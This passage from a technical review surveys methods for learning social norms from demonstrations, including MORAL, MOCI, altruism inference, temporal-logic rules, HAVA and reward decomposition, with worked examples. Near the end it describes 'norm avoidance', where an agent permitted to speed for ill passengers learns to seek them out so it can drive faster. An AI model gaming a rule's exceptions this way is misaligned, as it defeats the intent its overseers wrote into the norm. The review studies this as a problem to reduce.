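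In the town example, suppose there are only two candidates. The first gives group A's reward a weight of 0.7 and group B's a weight of 0.3, and the second swaps these weights. They start out equally likely, so group A's average weight is 0.5 and the robot takes the long way. Someone compares a trip through the picnic field with one through the churchyard and prefers the picnic field. This answer has probability 0.85 under the first candidate and 0.15 under the second, so group A's average weight rises to 0.64. The robot still takes the long way, because the picnic field becomes the best route only when that weight exceeds 0.67. A second such answer raises the weight to 0.69, and the robot starts crossing the picnic field.

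The algorithm searches for questions where either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights. Asking for a comparison between two routes that both groups rank the same way would waste a question.

### MORAL's experiments

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two grid worlds, where programs supplied both the demonstrations and the answers. In *Emergency*, an agent has 75 steps on a 6 by 6 grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The task reward depends only on time at the extinguisher. The agent learned to help people from 50 demonstrations, then received 25 answers that always favoured saving more people, with ties broken by time at the extinguisher.

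On average it saved 5.76 people and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. An earlier method, which learns a single reward network from comparisons alone, saved 5.62 people but spent only about 12 steps there, even with 1,000 answers. But the earlier method had neither the demonstrations nor the task reward, so these results are more informative about how much that extra information helps than about how to combine values.

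In *Delivery*, the goals conflict because an agent has only 50 steps on a 16 by 16 grid to deliver packages, help people and clean dirty tiles, which isn't enough time for everything. One expert helps people and the other cleans, but both avoid breaking vases. The researchers ran MORAL with many different target ratios of the three activities, using 25 answers each time. Most of the policies came close to their targets. Agents with more weight on deliveries broke more vases, because the delivery reward doesn't penalize this.

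In another test, the agent used only the two experts' rewards, and the answers always favoured the trajectory with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. MORAL allows only weights of zero or more, so it cannot combine two rewards that both discourage breaking vases into one that encourages it. The researchers note that this protection requires every expert's reward to be safe. If even one expert liked breaking vases, the person answering could shift all the weight to that expert.

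Human answers will be less consistent than a program's. When the researchers replaced 10% of the answers with random ones, the policies matched their targets noticeably less well, although adding more noise had a smaller effect. Even with 30% random answers, well-chosen questions did slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers.

### Finding groups in unlabelled recordings

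MORAL requires each recording to be labelled with the expert who produced it, but recordings of people on a pavement don't have such labels. Shah and colleagues propose Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), which sorts recordings into groups with different preferences and infers the prohibitions all the groups share.

MOCI uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. It first uses the current estimate of each group's reward to calculate the probability that each trajectory came from each group. It then refits each group's reward by maximum entropy IRL, weighting each trajectory by its probability of belonging to that group. If the current estimates matched groups A and B and the groups were equally common, a trip across the picnic field would belong to group A with probability 0.80/0.81, or about 99%. A trip the long way would count half towards each group.

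However, MOCI couldn't discover these groups from a single three-way choice per person. One reward already fits the pooled counts of 81, 81 and 38 perfectly, so splitting the walkers into groups can't improve the fit. MOCI would need data from longer trips past several churchyards and picnics, where someone who avoids the first set of graves usually avoids the next.

To find shared prohibitions, the algorithm runs Scobee and Sastry's greedy search on all the recordings together, so it can forbid a state only if nobody in any group entered it.

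In the main experiment, simulated walkers crossed a 6 by 6 grid from corner to corner. Ten trajectories came from a walker who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, and neither could enter water. MOCI recovered both preferences from the 20 shuffled trajectories and marked the water as forbidden. It also marked several harmless tiles that neither walker had visited, as that search tends to do.

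On a 5 by 5 grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for maximum likelihood constraint inference and 0.36 for ICRL. The grouping probably explains little of this advantage. In a separate test on 50 random datasets with two kinds of walker, Shah and colleagues compared MOCI with a version that assumed a single group:

| | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
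| Error in the constraints | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of marked states that were truly forbidden | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Share of forbidden states found | 93.5% | 95.5% |

The designer also has to choose the number of groups in advance. With too few, MOCI may fit a single distorted reward to demonstrators with different values, and with too many, it may split one kind of behaviour across two groups.

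A further limitation, which matters more for norms, is that MOCI treats something as a prohibition only if every group respects it. Since many people in group B cross the churchyard, MOCI would classify group A's objection to walking on graves as a preference, like a liking for grass, which group A would say is a mistake.

### Agreeing on what values mean

MOCI describes its groups by how they weigh terrain. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) instead describes agents by how they weigh named values, such as comfort or sustainability. Its method learns what each value means from experts who compare trajectories by that value alone, then uses IRL to find the weights that explain each agent's behaviour.

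In one of their examples, a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway even though the city route scores better on efficiency, which matters more to them. The weights make sense only alongside the units used to measure each value.

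In one test, simulated firefighters weighed professional practice against saving people regardless of the consequences. The learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones and predicted more than 99% of the agents' preferences between random pairs of trajectories.

The other test, on a road network based on part of Shanghai, went less well. The learned policies chose the same routes as the simulated drivers, but some of the inferred weights were wrong. One driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, and the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also used less fuel, so caring about either speed or fuel could lead to the same routes. The inferred sustainability weight therefore wrongly implies that this driver cared about the environment, and the method's predictions might fail on a network where the fast roads used more fuel.

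Conditions in both tests favoured the method. The weights came from the agents' exact policies instead of a limited number of recordings, and the agents were programs that actually maximised a weighted sum of values.

The approach also assumes that everyone agrees on what each value means and that someone has already listed the relevant values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this often isn't true. For example, some people think fairness means a balance of give and take, while others think it means sharing the work equally. Different weights on "fairness" can't represent that disagreement.

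### Altruism and personal reward

Someone who carries a colleague's box may care about the colleague or may just enjoy the exercise. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate the two. They model the reward of agent $i$ in a group of $n$ as

$$R_i=r_i+\frac{a_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}r_k$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's personal reward and $a_i$ is its level of altruism. An agent with $a_i=0$ ignores others, one with $a_i=1$ cares about the others' average reward as much as its own, and one with $a_i=-1$ wants to harm them as much as it wants to benefit itself.

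Suppose carrying the box gives the carrier a reward of −1 and the colleague a reward of 2. Someone with an altruism of 0.6 gets −1 + 0.6 × 2 = 0.2 and helps. A purely selfish person who enjoys the exercise, and so gets a personal reward of 0.2 instead of −1, would also help. We can distinguish them by watching each with a second colleague, for whom the favour is worth only 1. The altruist now gets −0.4 and doesn't help, while the selfish person still does.

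Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. The personal rewards remain ambiguous if we observe only one group of agents, even if we know how altruistic everyone is, because potential-based changes to the rewards don't change the behaviour. If each agent appears in two groups that differ enough, we can recover the personal rewards up to a constant. In the best case, one additional agent and three groups are enough.

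They also tested their approach with somewhat antisocial simulated chefs in *Overcooked*, a video game in which chefs prepare meals together. They used the inferred rewards to build chefs with new levels of altruism. When a method failed to separate altruism from personal reward, the supposedly altruistic chefs could end up working against their partners, but observing several groups prevented this.

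The model assumes that people know each other's personal rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. Many people are more generous to friends than to strangers, so changing their partner would change the altruism that the method is meant to measure.

### Two cultural groups in a cooking game

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used another version of *Overcooked* to study 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each player had 60 seconds to cook as many onion soups as possible. The other chef, secretly a computer program, had to walk much further for onions. The player could help by leaving onions on a counter between the two kitchens, but this took time away from their own cooking.

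In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant but less than half a standard deviation, so the groups overlapped a great deal. In the second round, players moved to the worse kitchen, where the program helped a random half of them. Those who received help shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first, and the difference between the cultural groups was no longer significant.

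The researchers used maximum entropy IRL with a neural network to learn a reward from each group's first round. They measured altruism by a "sharing ratio", the average learned reward along paths where the player carries an onion to the shared counter, divided by the average along paths where the player carries one to their own pot. The Latino group's reward had a higher ratio than the White group's, and both ratios fell between those of an agent that always shared and one that never did. The two groups ranked the same way in six new kitchen layouts.

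They then applied the rewards to a different problem, in which an agent decides at each step whether to give money to a poorer agent. They translated the kitchen features by hand, so that "the other chef has an onion" became "the other agent has the resource". This feature had a value of 0.27 in the Latino group's reward and 0.08 in the White group's, and the agent with the Latino group's reward donated more often.

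This is unusually good evidence that IRL can detect a difference between groups of real people. It is less clear whether that difference is a cultural value. Women made up 78% of the White participants but 52% of the Latino participants, and the researchers mention gender as another possible influence on sharing. Participants' pay didn't depend on their score, so sharing lost them no money. No people played the donation game, so the study can't show that the agents donated as members of the two groups would have. The effect of receiving help also suggests that a minute's experience can change sharing by at least as much as the two groups differed.

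### Who chooses the groups and the weights

Oliveira and colleagues divided their participants by ethnic identity. They could have divided them by gender or political leaning and learned different rewards from the same games. The method pools everyone within each group, including people who never shared an onion and people who shared many. Smaller groups would reduce this problem but leave less data for each.

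If the researchers had pooled all 300 participants, the average would have been about 0.18 onions per soup. That figure matches neither group and depends on how many people they happened to recruit from each. The same could happen in the town. With 300 recordings from group B and 100 from group A, the pooled penalty would be 1.85 for graves and 2.91 for picnics, and the robot would always cross the churchyard.

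Learning the rewards separately makes this choice explicit but doesn't settle it. If group B really is three times as large and every person counts equally, its reward gets a weight of 0.75 and the robot crosses the churchyard. If each group counts equally, the robot takes the long way. Both rules are reasonable, and they use the same two inferred rewards. Rescaling the rewards, as MORAL does, involves a similar choice, because it treats each expert's usual return as equally important even if one expert has much more at stake.

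In MORAL, whoever answers the questions determines the weights. Someone from group A would probably steer the robot to the picnic field, and someone from group B to the churchyard. If they took turns answering, the algorithm would treat their disagreement as noise in one person's answers. Peschl and colleagues mention a voting scheme for conflicting values as an alternative, but it requires writing down each value explicitly and deciding who or what gets a vote.

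More recordings can show more precisely what each group does and how strongly it seems to care, but they can't settle whether group A's objection should bind people who don't share it, which is a moral or political question. Peschl and colleagues accept that technical methods can't decide by themselves which values an agent should have. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that learning from people without a reasonable moral system may lead to undesirable behaviour, so designers need to choose the teachers carefully. Oliveira and colleagues add that an agent could learn a group's prejudices, and suggest filtering what it learns and does. Choosing teachers and filtering both require a standard that comes from outside the demonstrations.

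A designer might try to avoid taking sides by respecting every group's strongest objections, which in the town means sending the robot the long way, round the edge. This gives each group a veto and makes everyone wait three minutes longer for their parcels. If a third group objected to robots on that path too, the robot would have no acceptable route, and someone would have to decide which objection to overrule.

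## Which norms can demonstrations not teach?

Even if everyone in a town shares the same values, recordings of their behaviour do not reveal some norms. A person's actions may reflect a mistake instead of a goal. What a norm requires today may depend on something that happened last week. People may also avoid something for reasons unrelated to right and wrong. More recordings of the same kind improve poor coverage but do not solve these problems.

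### Goals and mistakes

Suppose a driver saves ten seconds by squeezing past a cyclist instead of waiting. If he knows that one such pass in 1,000 ends in a collision, he values the harm at less than 10,000 seconds of his time, or under three hours. If he wrongly believes the risk is one in ten million, he could value the harm at a year of his time and still squeeze past. The recording is the same in both cases, but a car that knows the true risk should squeeze past if it adopts the callous driver's goals and wait if it adopts the mistaken driver's.

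Maximum entropy IRL allows for mistakes, but only random ones. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what a learner can infer if it doesn't know what kinds of mistakes people make. The paper models a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and bias. The learner sees only the policy $\pi$ and has to find a pair with $p(R)=\pi$. Every reward function fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns $\pi$.

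The usual response to such tricks is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Here are five explanations of someone who walks past a private garden on the pavement:

| What the walker wants | How the walker chooses |
|---|---|
| To arrive soon without trespassing | Plans fairly well, with ordinary human failings |
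| Nothing | Takes this route whatever the goal |
| To take exactly these steps | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly these steps | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To arrive late and trespass | Plans like the first walker, but for the opposite of the goal |

Any program for a correct explanation also gives us the walker's policy, since applying the planner to the reward produces it. The explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the policy. The three middle explanations are barely longer than the policy, so they are among the simplest. The sensible explanation at the top has to include the details of human error, such as the fact that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible explanation is therefore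 probably longer, although Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture.

The last explanation adds only two minus signs to the first, one for the reward and one for the planner, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether the walker wants to trespass. These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. The proofs cover languages in which operations such as reversing a reward take little code.

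A robot also can't guarantee a low loss by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that for every policy, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the greatest loss possible for any policy and any reward function.

Watching people in more environments can narrow down their reward function if we know they always choose well, but it doesn't help if we don't know how they plan. A walker who wants to trespass but always plans for the opposite of what they want will behave like a law-abiding walker in every environment.

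Varied environments become useful once we assume something about the planner. Suppose the driver stays well back from a badly wobbling cyclist. We would probably conclude that he cares about cyclists and had misjudged the ordinary risk, because we assume people judge obvious dangers roughly correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption and argue that observation alone can't supply it. They are not pessimistic, though, because people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must already share such assumptions. Some earlier systems infer preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning.

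Designers can easily rule out extreme, implausible explanations, such as the idea that the walker is trying to trespass and failing. The callous driver and the mistaken driver are harder to tell apart because both are common, and what the car learns depends on which one the designer assumes.

### Norms about the past

"Return what you borrowed" is difficult to learn even from people who never make mistakes. Suppose a household robot finds a ladder in the shed. It should leave the ladder there if the household owns it, and carry it next door if it belongs to the neighbour. If the state records only the positions of the robot and the ladder, the two cases are the same state. A reward $R(s,a,s')$ gives "carry the ladder next door" the same score in both, so no choice of weights can make the robot return only borrowed ladders.

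The designer can add to the state a record of whether the ladder is on loan. Each yes-or-no record splits every state into two versions, so $k$ independent records multiply the number of states by $2^k$. With 20 things to borrow, each state has 1,048,576 versions, and a robot with 100 possible positions has more than 100 million states. A linear reward might need only one extra weight per item, but ethics shaping counts people's actions in each state separately, so it would need demonstrations for every version.

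Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that IRL alone is not enough to learn norms that depend on history, unless each state includes the relevant history. Their example has three states, which we can picture as two houses, A and B, with an alley between them. A robot that enters the alley from A must go on to B, and a robot that enters from B must go on to A. For any reward on these states, there is a best policy with one fixed action per state, and a robot following it always leaves the alley toward the same house.

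A robot that always turns towards B reaches B, comes back into the alley and turns towards B again, so after at most one correct trip, every turn is wrong. This is worse than Arnold and colleagues report, as they write that such a policy breaks the norms half the time. If a robot without memory turns towards B with probability $x$, its long-run share of wrong turns is $x^2+(1-x)^2$. This is smallest at $x=1/2$, so the best such a robot can do is toss a coin, which still makes it wrong half the time.

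Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested the objection on a simulated care robot. At each step, the patient consents to care with probability 0.1 and withdraws consent with probability 0.1. The robot should give care only if the patient's latest signal was consent. The agent was trained by IRL on 30 demonstrations, each 30 steps long, from a program that knew the norm. Over 500 trials, it did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps.

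This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the state also recorded whether the robot had given care at the previous step. The robot could follow the norm with no other memory by obeying any signal it saw and otherwise repeating its last action, provided it never made a mistake. IRL couldn't learn to do this because the researchers gave it one feature for each state and none for actions. The robot's action affects only whether the next state records care, so a reward based only on states favours the same action everywhere. Always giving care would be wrong about half the time on average, as would never giving it. The alley example has no such workaround, so the general argument still holds.

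The designer could add the missing fact to the state, but Kasenberg and colleagues argue that choosing the right fact in advance is almost the same as knowing the norm. Recording everything doesn't work either, because the robot would never be in the same state twice and would have nothing to generalise from. This argument is convincing for norms that nobody anticipated, but it overstates the difficulty in narrow jobs. For example, the designer of a library robot knows that loans matter without knowing whether readers have a week or a month to return a book.

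The 2017 objection applies to IRL in which the reward depends only on the current state, and later work has extended IRL to rewards that depend on history. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds history to the demonstrations and infers a reward that may depend on it. It reports that its method compares favourably with an earlier one that could learn history-dependent rewards only if they were binary.

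Norms that depend on the present context are easier to learn from demonstrations than norms that depend on past events. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a privacy norm that applies when a domestic robot enters a bathroom where someone may be present. The robot needs to know which room it is entering, but not what happened earlier.

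### Recent counts are not a memory of events

Wu and Lin cite the 2017 objection as a reason to prefer ethics shaping over IRL. They claim that their method can learn norms that are complex in time because it keeps a queue of recent action counts. The queue tracks norms that change, such as a parking rule that the council abolishes in April. The norm about borrowed ladders, by contrast, stays the same all year, but what it requires in the shed depends on an earlier event.

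Suppose the queue for "ladder in the shed" holds 100 recent actions. In 51 cases, people left the ladder in the shed because the household owned it, and in 49 they returned it because it was borrowed. Everyone obeyed the norm. But returning the ladder is less common by two observations, so it looks like a violation, as the less common action did at the lamp post, and a robot that tends to return ladders receives a penalty. If a few more people borrow and return ladders the following week, the penalty switches to leaving the ladder in the shed, and the robot starts giving away ladders that the household owns.

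More frequent updates would only make these switches faster. Adding a loan record to the state would solve the problem, but it would do so for IRL too.

### Duty, habit or taste

Suppose ten people keep off a garden on an ordinary wet day. They may respect the owner's wishes, dislike wet shoes, or simply follow the route they always take. Their reasons make no difference until something changes:

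| Reason for keeping off | The owner invites people across the wet grass | The grass dries, with no invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for the owner | Cross | Keep off |
| Dislike of wet shoes | Keep off | Cross |
| Habit | Keep off | Keep off |

A designer who had thought of all three reasons could look for recordings of such occasions, but wouldn't know what to look for to cover a reason they hadn't thought of.

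The difference can be serious, as in a shop that Arnold and colleagues describe. A trinket costs 30 and is worth 60 to the customer, and a shoplifter who is caught loses 100. If we ignore a small penalty for time spent in the shop, buying gains the customer 30 and stealing gains $60-100q$ on average, where $q$ is the chance of being caught. A purely selfish customer therefore pays if $q$ is above 0.3 and steals if it is below.

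Arnold and colleagues use the shop to show that an agent trained on thieves' behaviour will learn to steal. Recordings of people who pay can cause the same problem. If the shop catches 40% of thieves, selfish and honest customers both pay, so the recordings don't distinguish them. A robot that infers the selfish customers' reward will pay in that shop but steal in one that catches 10% of thieves, where stealing gains 50.

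They also argue that an agent can learn what to do without learning why. If someone asks a robot in a queue what it is doing, the robot could describe its learned behaviour, say that it wants a ticket, or explain how a queue works. A learned reward doesn't give it a way to choose between these answers. Two quite different actions may also follow the same norm. For example, one visitor may attend to a patient in pain by calling a nurse, and another by holding the patient's hand.

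The reason for a norm also determines how far it extends. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that data-driven methods alone can't adequately capture this and need to be combined with common-sense inference. If people keep off a lawn to protect the seedlings, a delivery robot shouldn't leave a heavy parcel on it either. The walkers in the recordings had no parcels, so their behaviour can't teach this part of the norm.

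### Inferring rules instead of rewards

Arnold and colleagues propose a hybrid in which designers state norms as explicit logical rules, and the agent maximises its reward only among the actions that best satisfy those rules. Designers don't have to write every rule themselves. For example, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) infer rules from behaviour in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*.

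They use linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $\mathsf{G}$ means "now and always", $\mathsf{F}$ means "now or at some later time", and $\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next step". $\varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2$ means that $\varphi_2$ will eventually hold and $\varphi_1$ holds until then. The norm about loans needs only five symbols:

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{borrowed}\rightarrow\mathsf{F}\,\text{returned})$$

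A program converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as events happen. Two states are enough here, "nothing owed" and "something owed". The agent plans using both the automaton's state and the state of the world, so a robot in the shed can tell whether it owes anyone a ladder. The formula determines which part of the past to record, so the designer doesn't have to choose it in advance. Tracking twenty separate loans would still require $2^{20}$ combinations of these states.

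To compare formulas, Kasenberg and Scheutz calculate a violation cost. This is the smallest discounted number of steps that one would have to delete from a trajectory $\tau$ for the rest to satisfy the formula $\varphi$:

$$\mathrm{Viol}_{\varphi}(\tau)=\min_{N:\ \tau\setminus N\ \text{satisfies}\ \varphi}\ \sum_{t\in N}\gamma^{t}$$

Under the rule "never step on the grass" and a discount factor of 0.9, someone who is on the grass at steps 3 and 4 has a cost of 0.73 + 0.66 = 1.39, while someone who never leaves it has a cost of 10. A test that only checked whether the formula was true would treat them alike, since both break the rule.

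Kasenberg and Scheutz look for formulas that demonstrators violate much less than an agent moving at random. This comparison rules out formulas that are always true, which are never violated but explain nothing. They also favor short formulas. They search by genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidates and keeps the better ones. They demonstrated the method in two simple simulated worlds.

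In a 2018 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues applied the method to an agent that followed no norm. They gave each square of a 4 by 4 grid a random reward, trained an agent to maximise it, and inferred formulas from the agent's behaviour. In many of the 50 trials, a second agent that followed an inferred formula earned about as much reward as the first. They see this as an advantage, because the method can predict agents that aren't following norms. But an inferred formula is therefore no evidence of a norm, since the method also infers formulas from mere preferences. A person can read the formula and reject it, which would be much harder with the weights of a neural network.

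The same paper didn't use the method to learn the consent norm that IRL had failed to learn. According to the paper, the method should in principle find that norm, but only after a long search. The norm is 15 symbols long, and its three propositions and the eight operators can form more than 20 trillion formulas of that length, although many are equivalent.

### Written laws and learned manners

In *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), people write the safety and legal rules, which specify the permitted actions in each state, and a model trained on recordings estimates which actions people usually take. If the agent chooses an action that breaks a written rule, the system replaces it with the closest permitted one. The agent may depart from the learned norms, but this damages its reputation.

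The reputation $w$ is a number from 0 to 1, updated after every step:

$$w_{t+1}=\min\big(w_t+\alpha(e^{w_t}-1)+0.001,\;\delta_t\big)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is 1 if the latest action complied with both sets of norms, and falls towards 0 as the action moves further from either. A violation lowers the reputation at once, and good behaviour restores it slowly at first, then faster. If the designer sets $\alpha$ to 10, four good actions raise the reputation from 0 to 0.001, 0.012, 0.13 and then 1.

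The agent receives a positive task reward multiplied by $w$ and a negative one multiplied by $2-w$. With a reputation of 0, it therefore receives nothing for success and double every penalty.

In a small grid world, each step costs 1 point, the goal earns 100, and the learned norm is to keep off the lawn. Any violation lowers the reputation to 0. Varys and colleagues calculated the discounted return of three routes:

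| $\alpha$ | Good steps needed to recover | Worst route across the lawn | Less offending route across it | Route round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 2 | 7 | −5 | 73 | 67 |
| 1.2 | 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

The route round the lawn is best only when reputation recovers slowly enough. The penalty also depends on when the violation happens. With $\alpha$ = 1.2, a robot that steps on the lawn more than nine steps before the goal recovers its reputation in time to collect the full 100. It loses only about 8 points for the violation, so it would still take a short cut that saved ten steps. Varys and colleagues suggest making $\alpha$ low enough that recovery lasts as long as an acceptable trip, so the designer needs to know roughly how long trips will be.

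In their second test, a car in a traffic simulator had to cross a junction quickly but give way to a vehicle from the north. The written rules covered priority, safe speeds and a limit of 50 km/h, and the learned norms covered how drivers usually speed up and slow down. Each time step in the table is about a tenth of a second.

| Driver | Steps to cross | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated humans | 217–225 | Wait at the junction |
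| Written and learned norms | 225 | Waits at the junction |
| Written rules only | about 150 | Accelerates abruptly to avoid waiting |
| Learned norms only | about 160 | Crosses without giving way |

The comparison shows that written and learned norms can correct each other. The simulated drivers sometimes exceeded the speed limit, and the car with only learned norms copied them. In the combined system, the written limit prevented this. A written rule can therefore keep a system from copying a wrong that most people commit, provided someone recognises the wrong and writes the rule.

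The claim that the combined agent drives like a person is weaker. All the "human" drivers came from the same traffic model that enforced the safety rules. The car matched them only at the lowest of three values of $\alpha$, and finished in about 200 steps at the other two. A statistical test found no significant difference between the car and the drivers ($p$ = 0.42). This does not prove that the two are indistinguishable, though Varys and colleagues treat it as proof.

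HAVA doesn't identify people's reasons either. Varys and colleagues acknowledge that it accepts any legal learned behaviour, including antisocial behaviour. Its state includes the agent's reputation, which reflects recent bad behaviour but not that the agent owes someone a ladder. Both sets of norms depend on the current state, so the designer would still have to add the loan to it.

### Norms with exceptions

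Written rules also need exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis, proposes a pipeline in which advisers argue about whether a norm applies. The advisers represent stakeholders, who may disagree, and the agent learns from their verdict.

For example, a taxi has a norm against speeding. One adviser argues that the passenger urgently needs a hospital, which defeats the norm. Another replies that an ambulance is already waiting at the next corner, which defeats the exception and restores the norm. The system represents these arguments and the attacks between them as a graph, then works out which arguments survive. It converts the result into a training signal, from which the agent learns to do its task while giving priority to the norms that apply.

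Writing all these arguments by hand would be slow, so Alcaraz adds an algorithm called ARIA, which extracts them from data on past behaviour. The user has to supply the norm. ARIA therefore uses demonstrations only to learn when people set a norm aside, which is easier than discovering the norm. It could help with the driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a cyclist, if the cyclist appears in the data.

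Exceptions create a new problem, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. An agent that is allowed to speed when a passenger is ill could learn to seek out ill passengers so it can drive faster. It would never violate the norm as written, so counting violations wouldn't reveal the problem. The thesis proposes a definition of norm avoidance and ways to reduce it.

Alcaraz tested the parts separately. He trained agents in simulated taxi worlds, compared ARIA's accuracy with a standard classifier's on several datasets, and tried the remedies for norm avoidance in small decision problems. Separate tests can't show how the taxi would behave if ARIA extracted a false exception.

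### The cost of writing and checking rules

Explicit rules are easier to inspect than learned rewards, but they take work to apply. Normative restraining bolts penalise an agent for breaking explicit norms. The method can handle conditional duties and exceptions, but AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) reports that designers have to tune the penalties by trial and error, especially when norms conflict, and retrain the agent when norms change. A newer version treats each norm as a separate objective to address these limitations.

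Someone also has to connect the words in a rule to what the robot observes. To follow a rule about loans, the robot needs a reliable way to detect that something has been borrowed. If it detects each loan with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it has only a 36% chance of detecting all of 20 loans. If it misses one, it may keep a neighbour's ladder while following the rule according to its own records.

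A readable rule can still contain mistakes. The consent formula of Kasenberg and colleagues requires care "until" the patient withdraws consent, and their definition of "until" requires that the withdrawal eventually happen. If a patient consents once and never changes their mind, the robot breaks the rule however well it cares for them. This makes no difference in the simulation, because the patient keeps sending random signals and will almost certainly withdraw consent eventually. In a real home, the designer would need to notice the error and replace "until" with an operator that allows consent to last.

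## What can be seen inside an agent that has only one policy?

A mistake in a learned policy is much harder to find than the mistake in the consent rule, which anyone can find by reading the rule closely. Noothigattu and colleagues criticised ethics shaping for this reason in 2018, writing that in Wu and Lin's system "only one policy is maintained so it has no transparency". Their own system has a task policy and a constraint policy, and an observer can see which one the agent is following at every step.

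Transparency, in a definition borrowed from robotics, is "a mechanism to expose the decision making of the robot". When the delivery robot goes round a bus queue, this definition covers several things an observer might want to know: which norm the robot has learned, whether that norm affected this turn, why it outweighed the time lost, and whether the robot was right to turn.

### Where the task and the norm meet

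A designer can combine the task with the norm in the recordings, in the reward, or in the choice between policies.

The designer might combine them in the recordings by mixing the ten couriers' trips with ten trips by the task policy, which always drives through the queue. Eleven of the 20 trips then go through the queue, eight go round it, and one takes the long way. Fitted to these trips, maximum entropy IRL still gives minutes saved a weight of 2.08, but the weight on people forced aside changes from −1.39 to −0.59. A robot that maximises this reward drives through the queue.

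An observer can read the −0.59 but can't tell where it came from. Twenty fairly inconsiderate couriers who split 11 to 8 to 1 would produce the same weights as ten considerate ones mixed with the task policy. The designer can avoid this problem by keeping the couriers' recordings separate and running IRL on them alone.

If the designer adds an inferred reward to the task reward, the two remain separate functions, so an observer can read the norm from the inferred one. But training on their sum produces a single Q-value for each action, which doesn't show how much the norm contributed.

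Ethics shaping also combines the two in the reward, but it adds a shaping reward instead of an inferred one. An observer can look up what people usually do at the queue and log every penalty and bonus the robot receives during training. Both give some evidence of which norm the robot learned, so the claim of "no transparency" is too strong.

But such a log is easy to misread, because the correction shrinks as the robot's policy approaches the human one. In the earlier example, the penalty at the queue falls from 2.38 to about 0.58 during training. Someone who read only the last entries would see a weak penalty and might miss that it had reversed the robot's preference.

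### One Q-value, two explanations

Suppose the robot's merged Q-values are 5 for driving through the queue and 6 for going round, so it goes round. Two very different robots could have these values:

| Action | Robot A: task + norm | Robot B: task + norm | Merged Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the queue | 10 − 5 | 5 + 0 | 5 |
| Go round | 6 + 0 | 6 + 0 | 6 |

Robot A gives up 4 points of task value because of the people in the queue. Robot B has learned no norm and goes round because that is better for the task. They would act differently if the queue were twice as long and roadworks reduced the value of going round to 4. Robot A would still go round, because its value for driving through would fall to 0, but Robot B would drive through.

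The designer can preserve this difference without a second policy by storing two Q-values for each action, $Q^R$ for the task reward and $Q^C$ for the constraint reward. The robot takes the action with the highest sum. After each step it updates both:

$$Q^{R}(s,a)\leftarrow Q^{R}(s,a)+\eta\big[r^{R}+\gamma Q^{R}(s',a^{*})-Q^{R}(s,a)\big]$$

$$Q^{C}(s,a)\leftarrow Q^{C}(s,a)+\eta\big[r^{C}+\gamma Q^{C}(s',a^{*})-Q^{C}(s,a)\big]$$

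Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $a^{*}$ is the action with the highest sum in the new state. Both updates must use the same $a^{*}$ because the robot follows only one policy. Adding the two updates gives the ordinary Q-learning update for the merged reward. With a table of Q-values, the robot therefore learns the same policy it would have learned from the merged reward, and an observer can also see whether a total of 5 comes from 10 − 5 or 5 + 0. This technique is usually called reward decomposition.

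Values can be separated into their components in ethics shaping too. In the earlier example, training ends with merged values of 1.42 for driving through and 1.58 for going round, from which a reader can learn almost nothing about a norm. The separate components are 2 − 0.58 and 1 + 0.58, which show that the robot would have preferred driving through without the norm. An agent with only one policy can therefore be transparent, although Wu and Lin's published system merges the two values.

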